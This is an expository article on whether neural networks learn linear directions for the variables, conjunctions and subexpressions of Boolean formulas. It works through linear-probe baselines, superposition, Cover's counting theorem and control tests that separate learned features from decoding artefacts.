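# Do neural networks learn directions for the variables, conjunctions and subexpressions of Boolean formulas?

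## Boolean formulas, hidden activations and feature directions

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false statements using AND, OR and NOT, and its truth value depends only on theirs. A neural network is a system of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, with numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Even a small network can learn to compute a Boolean formula from examples, without being given the formula. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, suspect that networks store the properties they compute as directions, meaning fixed combinations of neuron outputs. This is easier than usual to check with Boolean formulas, because we can list the properties to look for: the variables, the ANDs of variables, and the larger parts built from them.

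### Formulas and their parts

Take the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d). Each of its four variables has the value 1 for true or 0 for false. The sign ∧ stands for AND, which is true when both sides are true, and ∨ for OR, which is true when at least one side is. NOT, with the sign ¬, turns true into false and false into true. XOR, the "exclusive or" with the sign ⊕, is true when exactly one of two variables is true. A truth table lists the result for every combination of values, so for two variables it has four rows:

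| a | b | a ∧ b | a ∨ b | a ⊕ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) has four variables, so its truth table has sixteen rows. The formula is true on seven of them, because a and b are both true in four rows, c and d are both true in four, and one row is in both groups.

A subexpression is any part of a formula that has its own truth value. Working out a row of a truth table by hand means evaluating every subexpression. *Truth tables*, a set of logic notes from the Australian National University, describes how to do this by copying the variables' values under their letters and then writing the value of each part under its connective. In (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), if a, b and d are true and c is false, then a ∧ b gets a 1, c ∧ d gets a 0, and the OR of the two gets a 1.

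The example is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning it is an OR of clauses. *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020) gives the standard definitions. A literal is a variable or a negated variable, and a clause is an AND of literals. The size of a formula is its number of clauses, and its width is the number of literals in its longest clause. The example has size two and width two. XOR also has a DNF, (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b). Every truth table has one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) constructs it by writing one clause for each row where the result is true and joining the clauses with OR.

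That recipe turns the example into seven clauses of four literals each, with the same truth table as the original two short clauses. Another equivalent formula is (a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d), which does not contain a ∧ b. Two networks could therefore be right on all sixteen inputs while computing quite different subexpressions, so we can't tell from a network's answers which subexpressions it computes.

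### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network that can compute the example has one layer of neurons between input and output. It takes the vector x = (a, b, c, d) and computes

h = ReLU(Wx + t),

where W is a matrix of weights, t is a vector of offsets (biases), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute many ANDs at once, uses a layer of the same form. The vector h is the hidden activation: one number per hidden neuron, for one particular input. The output is a weighted sum of these numbers, which a final cut-off turns into true or false.

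The example needs a hidden layer because a weighted sum of a, b, c and d with a cut-off can't compute the formula. The inputs 1100 and 0011 make the formula true, and 1010 and 0101 make it false. Both pairs add up to 1111, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total. But to compute the formula, the sum would have to be above the cut-off for both true inputs and below it for both false ones, which would give the true pair a larger total.

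One hidden neuron can compute an AND of two variables. Give it a weight of 1 on a, a weight of 1 on b and a bias of −1, and its output is

ReLU(a + b − 1).

The sum inside the brackets is −1 when both variables are false, 0 when only one is true and 1 when both are true, so the ReLU's output is positive only when both are true. A second neuron computes ReLU(c + d − 1). The output neuron adds the two results and outputs "true" when the total exceeds 0.5.

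In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on formulas of this type and found that the neurons compute ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), where b is a learned real number and not exactly 1. They call this soft Boolean logic.

### Feature directions and linear probes

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the input alone, so a feature exists whether or not any network computes it. In the example, the features include a, a ∧ b, the whole formula, and irrelevant combinations such as a ⊕ c.

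A feature direction is a fixed vector in the network's activation space (the space with one axis per neuron) along which the activation changes with the value of one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear when the activation is a sum of such vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The hand-built network's representation is linear in this sense, because its activation is (a ∧ b) times the vector (1, 0) plus (c ∧ d) times the vector (0, 1). The activation is linear in the two features even though both features are non-linear functions of the input. Each of these two directions runs along the axis of a single neuron, but feature directions don't have to.

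To look for a feature, researchers commonly use a linear probe, a tool that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced. They run the network on many inputs, record the hidden activation for each, label it with the feature's true value, and fit the weights w and the offset s in

ŷ = g(w · h + s).

For regression, g leaves the score unchanged. For classification, it converts the score into a probability, and with two classes the probe predicts "true" when w · h + s is positive. A feature is decodable when a linear probe can predict it. On the hand-built network, w = (1, 0) and s = −0.5 decode a ∧ b without error. The variable a can't be decoded without error, because the nine of the sixteen inputs that satisfy neither AND all produce the activation (0, 0), and a is true in three of them. No method of decoding can distinguish those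 three inputs from the other six, and the best possible guess about a is right on twelve of the sixteen inputs.

A probe's weights generally differ from the feature's direction. Suppose a layer adds the vector (1, 0) when a ∧ b is true and (1, 1) when c ∧ d is true. A probe for a ∧ b with the weights (1, 0) would give 1 for both vectors. The weights (1, −1) give 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so they isolate a ∧ b even though they point in a different direction from (1, 0). Garg and colleagues write the general reading for feature i as Σⱼ zⱼ (wᵢ · rⱼ), where zⱼ is the value of feature j, rⱼ its direction and wᵢ the probe for feature i. Every term with j ≠ i is interference from another feature, so a good probe must be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions.

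Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, which may be worth the interference it causes. For example, five features can be represented by five arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper and spaced 72 degrees apart. The sheet has only two dimensions, so the arrows cannot all be at right angles. When one feature is active, a reading along either neighbouring arrow gives about 0.31 instead of 0, and a reading along either far arrow gives about −0.81. A ReLU with a small negative bias removes all four errors. When several features are active at once, the errors add up and are harder to filter out, so superposition works better for sparse inputs, where few variables are true at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network stored only the two most important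 features, at right angles, when features were often active, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when features were sparse.

The number of features that fit depends heavily on how many are active at once. For k active features in d dimensions, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the interference in a single reading on the order of √(k/d), or roughly a tenth of the signal for four active features in 400 dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m neurons are enough for linear probes to read all m features, and that this number cannot be made much smaller. A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. Conjunctions add many more features, since 100 variables have 4,950 pairwise ANDs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that the naive design uses one neuron for each. It is less certain whether large language models rely on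 superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several unrelated features even when there is room for all of them.

### Decodable, represented, used

"The network has a direction for a ∧ b" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

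Saying that a network has learned a direction for a ∧ b may mean only that a probe can decode a ∧ b from its activations. If a layer's two neurons simply copy a and b, a probe that adds their values and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5 predicts a ∧ b perfectly, even though only the probe computes the conjunction. A probe's score therefore means little until we compare it with the best score that the variables alone allow.

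A stronger reading is that the network represents a ∧ b along its own direction, separate from those for a and b. One can test this with c and d fixed by taking the activation with a and b both true, subtracting the activations with only a true and with only b true, and adding back the activation with neither true. The result is zero for the copying layer and 1 for the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1). But in a layer that also stores the variables, the same leftover direction can be read as AND, OR or XOR, because a ⊕ b equals a + b − 2(a ∧ b) and a ∨ b equals a + b − (a ∧ b). Elhage and colleagues concede more generally that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

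The strongest reading is that the network uses the direction to produce its output. If we add a third neuron, ReLU(a + c − 1), to the hand-built network and give it an output weight of zero, a ∧ c is perfectly decodable and has its own direction, but it doesn't affect the output. No probe of the hidden layer can detect this, so we have to change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes.

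The literature sometimes conflates these claims. Garg and colleagues observe that writers often treat linear representation and linear decoding as equivalent, and they quote *Toy Models of Superposition* as an example. The word "feature" adds to the confusion. Barez and colleagues define it to include causal relevance, so an unused direction would not count as a feature in their sense.

### Why Boolean formulas, and in which form

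A researcher who finds a direction in a language model has little to check it against, because nobody has a list of the true features. With a Boolean formula, that list exists before training starts. Adler and colleagues also chose Boolean formulas because examples take almost no effort to generate and the experimenter controls exactly how many features there are and how they interact. In one series they kept the input at 32 variables and the width at four, and raised the number of clauses from 2 to 64 to see where learning failed. For small formulas, researchers can test every possible input instead of a sample. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) evaluates every hidden unit on the full truth table, which has 16 inputs for four variables and 65,536 for sixteen. For 32 variables the table has more than four billion inputs, and Adler and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples.

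The way inputs are sampled affects the results. An OR of eight separate two-variable ANDs is true on about 90% of uniformly random inputs, so a network that always answered "true" would be right about 90% of the time. For a formula of this shape, Adler and colleagues drew true and false cases equally often, with between two and six variables true in each input. It is also uncertain how far these results apply to larger systems. Adler and colleagues suggest that soft Boolean formulas may be central to many more complex computations, but they call the idea speculative, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what their toy models imply for real networks.

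Experiments come in two forms. In the first, the researcher trains a network on one fixed formula and gives it only the values of the variables, such as 1, 1, 0, 1. The input doesn't include the formula, so if the network learns the formula, it must store it in its weights. The clause a ∧ b is the same clause on every input, so it makes sense to look for one direction that represents it.

In the second form, the network reads the formula itself as text, such as "(true AND true) OR (false AND true)", and has to work out both its structure and its value. The usual architecture is the transformer, which keeps a separate activation vector for each position in the text. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer which runs the same layers repeatedly can evaluate such formulas, with a slot for the value of every subexpression. The proof doesn't establish what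 training would produce. Some tasks also require the model to write out the intermediate values. For example, a prompt in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) numbers the subformulas and requests a T or an F after each number. A correct list is evidence about the model's output, but researchers still have to test the hidden activations separately. Because the formula changes from one input to the next, the natural candidate to test for is a reusable direction for "the subexpression that ends here is true", rather than a direction for a ∧ b. The researcher has to choose a position in the text as well as a layer before fitting a probe.

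## What a linear probe can read from the variables alone

Suppose a hidden layer only copies or mixes the variables, so that its activation is h = Mx + t for a fixed matrix M and vector t. A probe on this layer outputs w · h + s, which is also a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. The probe therefore can't do better than a weighted sum of a, b, c and d, even if the layer has thousands of neurons. The variables-only baseline for a feature is the best score such a sum can reach.

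The baseline depends on the feature, the measure of success and the mix of inputs. The next three subsections assume that every combination of truth values is equally likely.

### Accuracy on a conjunction

As the earlier example of a copying layer showed, a + b with a cut-off at 1.5 classifies a ∧ b perfectly. For an AND of k variables, the cut-off is k − 0.5. A negated variable gets a weight of −1, so a ∧ ¬b is true exactly when a − b is above 0.5. A linear probe can therefore decode every clause of every DNF formula without error from a copy of the variables, so perfect accuracy on a clause is no evidence that the network computed it.

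Features like these are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the inputs that make them true from those that make them false. The boundary is a line for two variables, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. Of the 16 functions of two variables, 14 are linearly separable, and the exceptions are XOR and its negation. The share falls quickly as variables are added, to 104 of 256 functions for three variables and 1,882 of 65,536 for four. Unfortunately, the features researchers most often look for, ANDs and ORs of single variables, are always linearly separable.

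### Variance explained

Regression is a stricter test than classification, because the probe has to output 1 for true and 0 for false, not just a value on the right side of a cut-off. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the feature.

The best linear fit to a ∧ b is (a + b)/2 − 1/4. It outputs −1/4 when neither variable is true, 1/4 when one is and 3/4 when both are. With a cut-off at 0.5 it classifies all four inputs correctly, but each output is off by 1/4. Its mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of a ∧ b is 3/16, so it explains 2/3 of the variance.

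To get the figure for longer conjunctions, replace each variable x by z = 2x − 1, which is 1 for true and −1 for false. As O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows, we can write any function of such variables in exactly one way as a sum of products, with one coefficient c_S for each subset S of the variables:

f = Σ_S c_S ∏_{i∈S} zᵢ.

For an AND, the coefficients are easy to find. The factor (1 + z)/2 is 1 when the variable is true and 0 when it is false, so the AND of k variables is the product of k such factors. Multiplying them out gives each of the 2ᵏ possible products once, always with the coefficient 1/2ᵏ. With two variables the result is

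a ∧ b = 1/4 + z_a/4 + z_b/4 + z_a z_b/4.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) illustrates the same expansion with the two-variable AND, but uses −1 for true, which changes only the signs.

On uniform inputs, the different products are uncorrelated. Multiplying any two of them leaves at least one variable, which is 1 as often as it is −1, so the average is zero. The variance of f is therefore the sum of all its squared coefficients except the constant's, and the best linear fit consists of the constant and the single-variable terms of the expansion. Changing any of those coefficients adds error, and no linear fit can reduce the error from the remaining terms.

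An AND of k variables has 2ᵏ − 1 products besides the constant, all with the same squared coefficient, and k of them are single variables. The best linear fit therefore explains

k / (2ᵏ − 1)

of the variance. That is 2/3 for two variables, 3/7 for three and 4/15 for four, or about 67%, 43% and 27%. If a probe explains 95% of the variance of a four-way clause on uniform inputs, the layer must contain more than a linear copy of the variables.

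The fitted regression's accuracy can also be misleading. When all k variables are true, its output is (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is only 5/16 for a four-way AND. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would classify every input as false and still be right on 15 of 16. A cut-off of 1/4 would classify all 16 correctly.

### XOR and the whole formula

If z_a and z_b are the variables a and b written as ±1, then a ⊕ b equals (1 − z_a z_b)/2. This expression has no single-variable terms, so the best linear fit is the constant 1/2, and the variables explain none of the variance.

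Accuracy is a more lenient measure. No linear classifier gets all four rows of a XOR b right, because the two false inputs, 00 and 11, have the same sum as the two true ones, 01 and 10. But a probe that computes a ∨ b is wrong only on 11, so it scores 75%. A linear probe can't do better on XORs of more variables. If we fix all but two variables, the formula reduces to the XOR of those two or its negation, so the probe gets at most three of every four inputs right.

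A fitted probe may score well below 75%. When the four rows are equally common, least squares and logistic regression both give zero weights, so the probe only guesses. Small imbalances in a sample then determine which rows it gets right. The 75% ceiling is still the right score to beat, including for the XOR probes that researchers have trained on language models.

The formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) is also not linearly separable, because 1100 + 0011 = 1010 + 0101, as explained earlier, so no linear probe on the variables can get every input right. But a probe with weights 1, 1, 2, 2 and a cut-off of 3.5 is right on 15 of 16 inputs, or 93.75%, without access to either clause. It correctly answers "true" when c and d are both true, since the score is at least 4, and when a, b and exactly one of c and d are true, since the score is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An input that makes the formula false has at most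 one true variable in each pair, so it scores at most 3 and is also classified correctly. The only mistake is 1100, which makes the formula true but scores 2.

A standard probe would not find those weights. The formula treats its four variables alike, so least squares gives them equal weights, and the resulting probe answers "true" when at least three variables are true. It is wrong on 1100 and 0011, so it classifies 14 of the 16 inputs correctly. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights also gives equal weights and 14 correct answers. Either way, decoding this formula with 90% accuracy is very little evidence that a network represents more than the variables.

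The regression baseline follows from the expansion. The formula equals ab + cd − abcd, so the coefficient of each single variable is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. The squares of these four coefficients sum to 36/256. The formula is true on 7 of 16 inputs, so its variance is 63/256. The variables therefore explain 36/63 = 4/7 of the variance.

The table lists the baselines for uniform inputs. It includes the majority of three variables, which O'Donnell expands as (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃)/2.

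| Feature | True on | Best linear accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ∧ b | 1/4 of inputs | 100% | 2/3 |
| a ∨ b | 3/4 | 100% | 2/3 |
| a ∧ b ∧ c | 1/8 | 100% | 3/7 |
| a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ d | 1/16 | 100% | 4/15 |
| majority of a, b, c | 1/2 | 100% | 3/4 |
| (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) | 7/16 | 93.75% | 4/7 |
| a ⊕ b | 1/2 | 75% | 0 |

### Rare features

Experiments on superposition usually use sparse inputs, where the baselines are quite different. If each variable is independently true 10% of the time, a ∧ b is true on 1% of inputs, so a probe that always outputs "false" is right 99% of the time. For a three-way AND, it is right 99.9% of the time. *Compressed Computation* trained most of its networks on inputs with exactly 3 of 100 variables true. Any particular pair is then jointly true on about 0.06% of inputs, so always outputting "false" is right about 99.94% of the time. To keep the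 false cases from dominating training, the study reweighted the loss so that pairs with neither, one or both variables true contributed equally.

Averaging a probe's accuracy on true cases with its accuracy on false cases removes the advantage of always answering "false", because any constant answer then scores 50%. However, a probe that computes a + b with a cut-off at 1.5 still scores 100% on a AND b.

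The regression baseline moves in the other direction. If p is the probability that a variable is true, we can write

ab = p² + p(a − p) + p(b − p) + (a − p)(b − p).

The last three terms are uncorrelated, and a linear fit can match every term except the final one. The fit explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is 2/3 at p = 0.5 but only 18% at p = 0.1. Sparse inputs therefore make plain accuracy almost useless as evidence for a conjunction, but make variance explained more informative.

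Accuracy and explained variance are both weaker tests for XOR when inputs are sparse. A probe that computes a ∨ b mispredicts a ⊕ b only when both variables are true. This happens 1% of the time on sparse inputs, so the highest accuracy a linear probe can reach from the variables alone rises from 75% on uniform inputs to 99%. The variables also explain 78% of the variance of a ⊕ b, compared with none on uniform inputs.

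Balancing the data changes the baselines too. If half of the examples have a and b both true, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining three rows, the variables explain 4/5 of the variance of a ∧ b instead of 2/3. This balancing has made a and b correlated. A baseline is safe to use only if it is computed on the same distribution of inputs as the probe's score.

### What untrained neurons add

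Beating the variables-only baseline shows that the layer contains something non-linear in the variables. It doesn't show that training put it there. To see why, hold all other variables fixed and define the interaction of a neuron with output h as

I = h(11) − h(10) − h(01) + h(00),

where the two digits are the values of a and b. This is the single-neuron version of the subtraction used earlier, and it is again zero for a neuron that only adds up its inputs.

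For a ReLU neuron, let u = w_a a + w_b b + t be the sum before the ReLU. If u is positive on all four rows, the ReLU changes nothing and the interaction is zero. If u is negative on all four, the output is always 0 and so is the interaction. If u is positive on some rows and negative on others, and neither weight is zero, the interaction is positive when the two weights have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

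A neuron with arbitrary weights of 0.8 on a and −0.5 on b, and a bias of 0.1, has sums of 0.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 on the rows 00, 01, 10 and 11. The ReLU turns the −0.4 into 0, so the interaction is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0 + 0.1 = −0.4. More generally, if all biases are zero, the other variables are false and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, then half of all neurons have a non-zero interaction, because half have weights of opposite sign on a and b. In those neurons, the size of the interaction equals the smaller of the two weights in absolute value.

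The output of the example neuron is

h = 0.1 + 0.8a − 0.1b − 0.4(a ∧ b).

A probe that can also read a and b from the layer can subtract their contributions and divide by −0.4, which leaves a ∧ b exactly. It can then decode XOR, since a ⊕ b = a + b − 2(a ∧ b). In a layer with more than two variables, the other variables change u from input to input, so the interaction between a and b varies and a single neuron gives a noisy reading. A probe can reduce this noise by averaging over many neurons, each with its own random weights.

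*Compressed Computation* gives a worked example with four types of neuron, all with a bias of 0.05. Their outputs and interactions are as follows if we ignore the other inputs.

| Weights on a and b | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

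A linear readout can compute a ∧ b from these neurons, even though none of them computes an AND. Adding the top and bottom rows, subtracting the two middle rows and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which is a ∧ b. For XOR, the weights are 20/3 on each of the two middle types and −40/3 on the bottom type. A linear readout can also compute any other truth table of a and b, because the four rows of outputs are linearly independent.

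The weights in this table are typical of what the study's networks learned, but the argument requires only independence, which random weights also provide. The study tested this in a version with 10,000 neurons by freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout, and the pattern of readout weights was similar. The study's author suggests an alternative interpretation, that any Boolean circuit can be read, with some error, from sparse features stored along sufficiently random directions.

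Some functions are harder to read than others, though. In the four-neuron example, the weight vector for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single variable. Longer readout weights amplify noise from the rest of the layer, and a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to avoid them. So we should expect a probe on an untrained layer to decode XORs with more error than the variables.

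### Cover's counting theorem

With enough neurons, even these differences disappear. The relevant result is a formula, usually credited to Thomas Cover, for the number of ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover attributes versions of the formula to several earlier authors and applies it to what are now called linear classifiers.

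Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points in N dimensions in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(p, N) be the number of true/false labellings of the points that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Now add another point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N − 1) such labellings. Hence

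C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and repeating this step down to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ (p − 1 choose i).

A probe's offset counts as one more dimension, so a layer with d neurons has N = d + 1. For a formula of four variables, p is 16, and there are 65,536 possible labellings, one for each function of the variables. If the sixteen activations are in general position, the number of decodable functions grows with the layer like this:

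| Neurons | Decodable functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,882 | 6% |
| 7 | 32,768 | 50% |
| 10 | 61,654 | 94% |
| 15 or more | 65,536 | 100% |

The probe in the last row reads fifteen neurons, so it has fifteen weights and an offset. Fitting it to sixteen inputs means solving sixteen independent equations in sixteen unknowns, which is possible for any set of targets. A regression therefore explains 100% of the variance of every function of the inputs, including functions unrelated to the formula. Beating the baseline of 4/15 for a four-way AND in such a layer is not evidence that the network learned a direction for it.

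A wide enough layer of random ReLU neurons will reach this state. It generally takes more than fifteen neurons, because those that are off on every input add nothing, and those that are on for every input add only another mixture of the variables. Cover showed in 1964 that the count also applies to points after any fixed transformation, including a non-linear one such as a hidden layer, as long as the transformed points are in general position.

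The variables themselves violate general position. The inputs are the corners of a cube, and any four corners that form a square are linearly dependent, since 00 + 11 = 01 + 10. A linear probe can therefore decode only 1,882 functions from a layer that just copies four variables, rather than the 3,882 in the table. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove that such dependencies always lower the count below Cover's formula for the number of dimensions that the points span. The number of neurons affects the count only through this span. A thousand neurons that mix four variables linearly still span four dimensions, so they make no more functions decodable than four neurons do. Interpreting a probe on a small Boolean network therefore requires knowing how many dimensions the activations span.

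For larger formulas, a linear probe can rarely decode every possible labelling of the full truth table. With 16 variables there are 65,536 inputs, so the layer would need 65,535 neurons. When a probe is fitted to a sample, the size of the sample matters. Cover found that a linear classifier can separate about two randomly labelled points per adjustable weight, and that the transition from separable to inseparable is sharp when there are many points and weights. By Orhan's approximation, a probe with 500 adjustable weights can fit half of all labellings of 1,000 points in general position. With 550 weights it can fit about 99.9% of them, and with 450 only about 0.1%.

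Researchers can test a probe on inputs it was not fitted to, but in a wide layer, fitting the other inputs perfectly may not determine the probe's answers on these. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the fitted points label it true and others label it false. For n fitted points in general position in a layer of d neurons, the new point is ambiguous for a share C(n, d)/C(n, d + 1) of the separable labellings. If a researcher fits a probe on fifteen neurons to 12 of the 16 inputs, the share is 100%, so a perfect fit to the 12 never determines the label of any of the other four. With four neurons, the share is about 41%.

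The probe's answers on the remaining inputs depend on which of the perfect solutions the fitting procedure selects. Cover's calculation does not account for the clusters that real classes often form, or for the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between them, and both may lead to a better solution. A high score on held-out inputs is therefore better evidence than a high score on the fitted ones. But a probe on an untrained layer can also score highly on held-out inputs, so researchers add controls such as running the same probe on a randomly initialised network.

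## Tests that separate a learned direction from an accident of decoding

Suppose a network with sixteen input variables, x₁ to x₁₆, has learned the formula (x₃ ∧ x₁₁) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₃), and a linear probe on a hidden layer decodes the clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁ better than the variables alone would allow. This could still be an accident. An untrained layer might give the same score, the layer might encode the final answer but not the separate clause, or it might encode the clause without that affecting the output. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. All counts assume uniform inputs and refer to the 16 combinations of the four variables in the formula.

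### Controls on the probe

Holding out whole combinations is a stronger test than splitting the inputs at random. Each of the 16 combinations occurs in 4,096 of the 65,536 possible inputs, so a random test set repeats combinations used to fit the probe. For example, one can fit a regression for x₃ ∧ x₁₁ without any input in which both variables are false, and then test it on those inputs. If the layer only copies the variables, the regression fits the other three cases exactly and, because it is linear, must output 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the missing one. If the layer is a single neuron that computes the AND, the regression outputs 0, which is correct. If the layer contains both the copies and the neuron, many solutions fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights outputs −1/3. A cut-off at 0.5 would hide these differences, since all three outputs count as "false".

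The next comparison fits the same probe to a network that hasn't learned the formula, such as the same architecture with its initial random weights. But training can also change the size of the weights, which affects how easily a probe can read interactions between variables. A useful second comparison is therefore a network whose trained weights have been shuffled within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

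A probe can do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early pretrained language model. Accuracy was 97.2% from the first layer, 96.6% from the second, and 96.3% from an untrained network that processed the same word vectors. They cite earlier work in which the trained network did clearly better once the probe had fewer training examples, which is a reason to repeat the comparison at several sample sizes.

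The researcher should also probe for conjunctions that the formula doesn't contain. x₃ ∧ x₉ is a better choice than x₁ ∧ x₂, because the network needs x₃ and x₉ but may have discarded x₁ and x₂. Like the clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁, x₃ ∧ x₉ is true on a quarter of inputs, and the variables alone explain 2/3 of its variance. The match is imperfect because the clause is more closely related to the final answer. If a layer holds the four variables and the truth value of the whole formula, but neither clause, then by the expansion from the previous section a linear probe explains 7/9 of the variance of x₃ ∧ x₁₁ (78%) and 55/81 of the variance of x₃ ∧ x₉ (68%). The answer alone produces this ten-point gap, so the gap isn't evidence that the layer holds the clause. One way to remove this effect is to use only inputs on which x₉ and x₁₃ are both true. The answer is then always "true", so it gives no information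 about x₃ ∧ x₁₁, and the baseline falls back to 2/3.

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the real task's 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting, slightly lowered selectivity.

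For our formula, each combination of values of the four variables plays the role of a word. The clause is true on 4 of the 16 combinations, so a matching control task labels 4 random combinations as true, which can be done in 1,820 ways. In a layer whose activations are in general position in fifteen dimensions, a linear probe can fit all 1,820 labelings, so its selectivity is zero. In a layer that only copies the four variables, a linear probe can fit only 88 of them, but it still decodes the clause perfectly. Its selectivity is therefore positive even though the network has computed nothing. We can use selectivity to detect a probe with too much freedom, but not to determine whether the network or the probe computed the AND.

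Control tasks have critics in linguistics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may have little in common with the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, although the study's other experiments suggested that the probe was highly selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This penalises a probe that needs many examples or complicated weights, even if it ends up accurate.

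*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of a language model will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. To correct for this, the study shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, fits a second probe to the shuffled labels and subtracts its score from the first probe's. The difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis. For our formula, the equivalent is to shuffle the clause labels among inputs with the same final answer. A probe that reads only the answer then does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

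### What remains after removing the variables

If the layer represents the clause separately, we should still be able to decode it at least partly after removing the variables x₃ and x₁₁ from the activations, though the result depends on how we remove them.

Suppose we delete the direction in which the activation changes, on average, when x₃ becomes true. In a layer with one neuron per clause, this average change is (1/2, 0), which lies along the clause's direction. Deleting it also deletes the clause, so a new probe for the clause fails even though the clause had a direction.

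It is safer to predict each neuron's output from the variables by linear regression and keep only what the regression can't explain. For the clause neuron, this remainder is 1/4 when x₃ and x₁₁ are equal and −1/4 when they differ. Because it is the same when both are true as when both are false, a probe for the clause explains only 1/3 of the clause's variance. The figure is low because we removed the variables' contribution from the activations but not from the clause, and it doesn't mean the network failed. If we remove that contribution from both, the neuron's remainder explains all of the clause's remaining variance, while a layer that only copies the variables has no remainder. As the first section explained, though, the same remainder could belong to an OR or an XOR, so this test detects an interaction between the variables but can't show that it is an AND.

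### The same direction in every context

If a direction represents x₃, it should do so whatever the values of the other variables. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured this property in recordings from monkeys' brains. They fit a linear decoder on some experimental conditions and test it on held-out conditions. Cross-condition generalisation performance is the average test accuracy over all ways of choosing the two groups. A related measure, the parallelism score, measures how close to parallel the directions found under different conditions are.

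They also tried both measures on a small artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. It learned to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as larger than 4 or not. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear decoder could read nearly all of these divisions from the second hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Decoding accuracy alone would therefore not have shown which two divisions the network had been trained on, but only those two generalised to new digits significantly better than chance.

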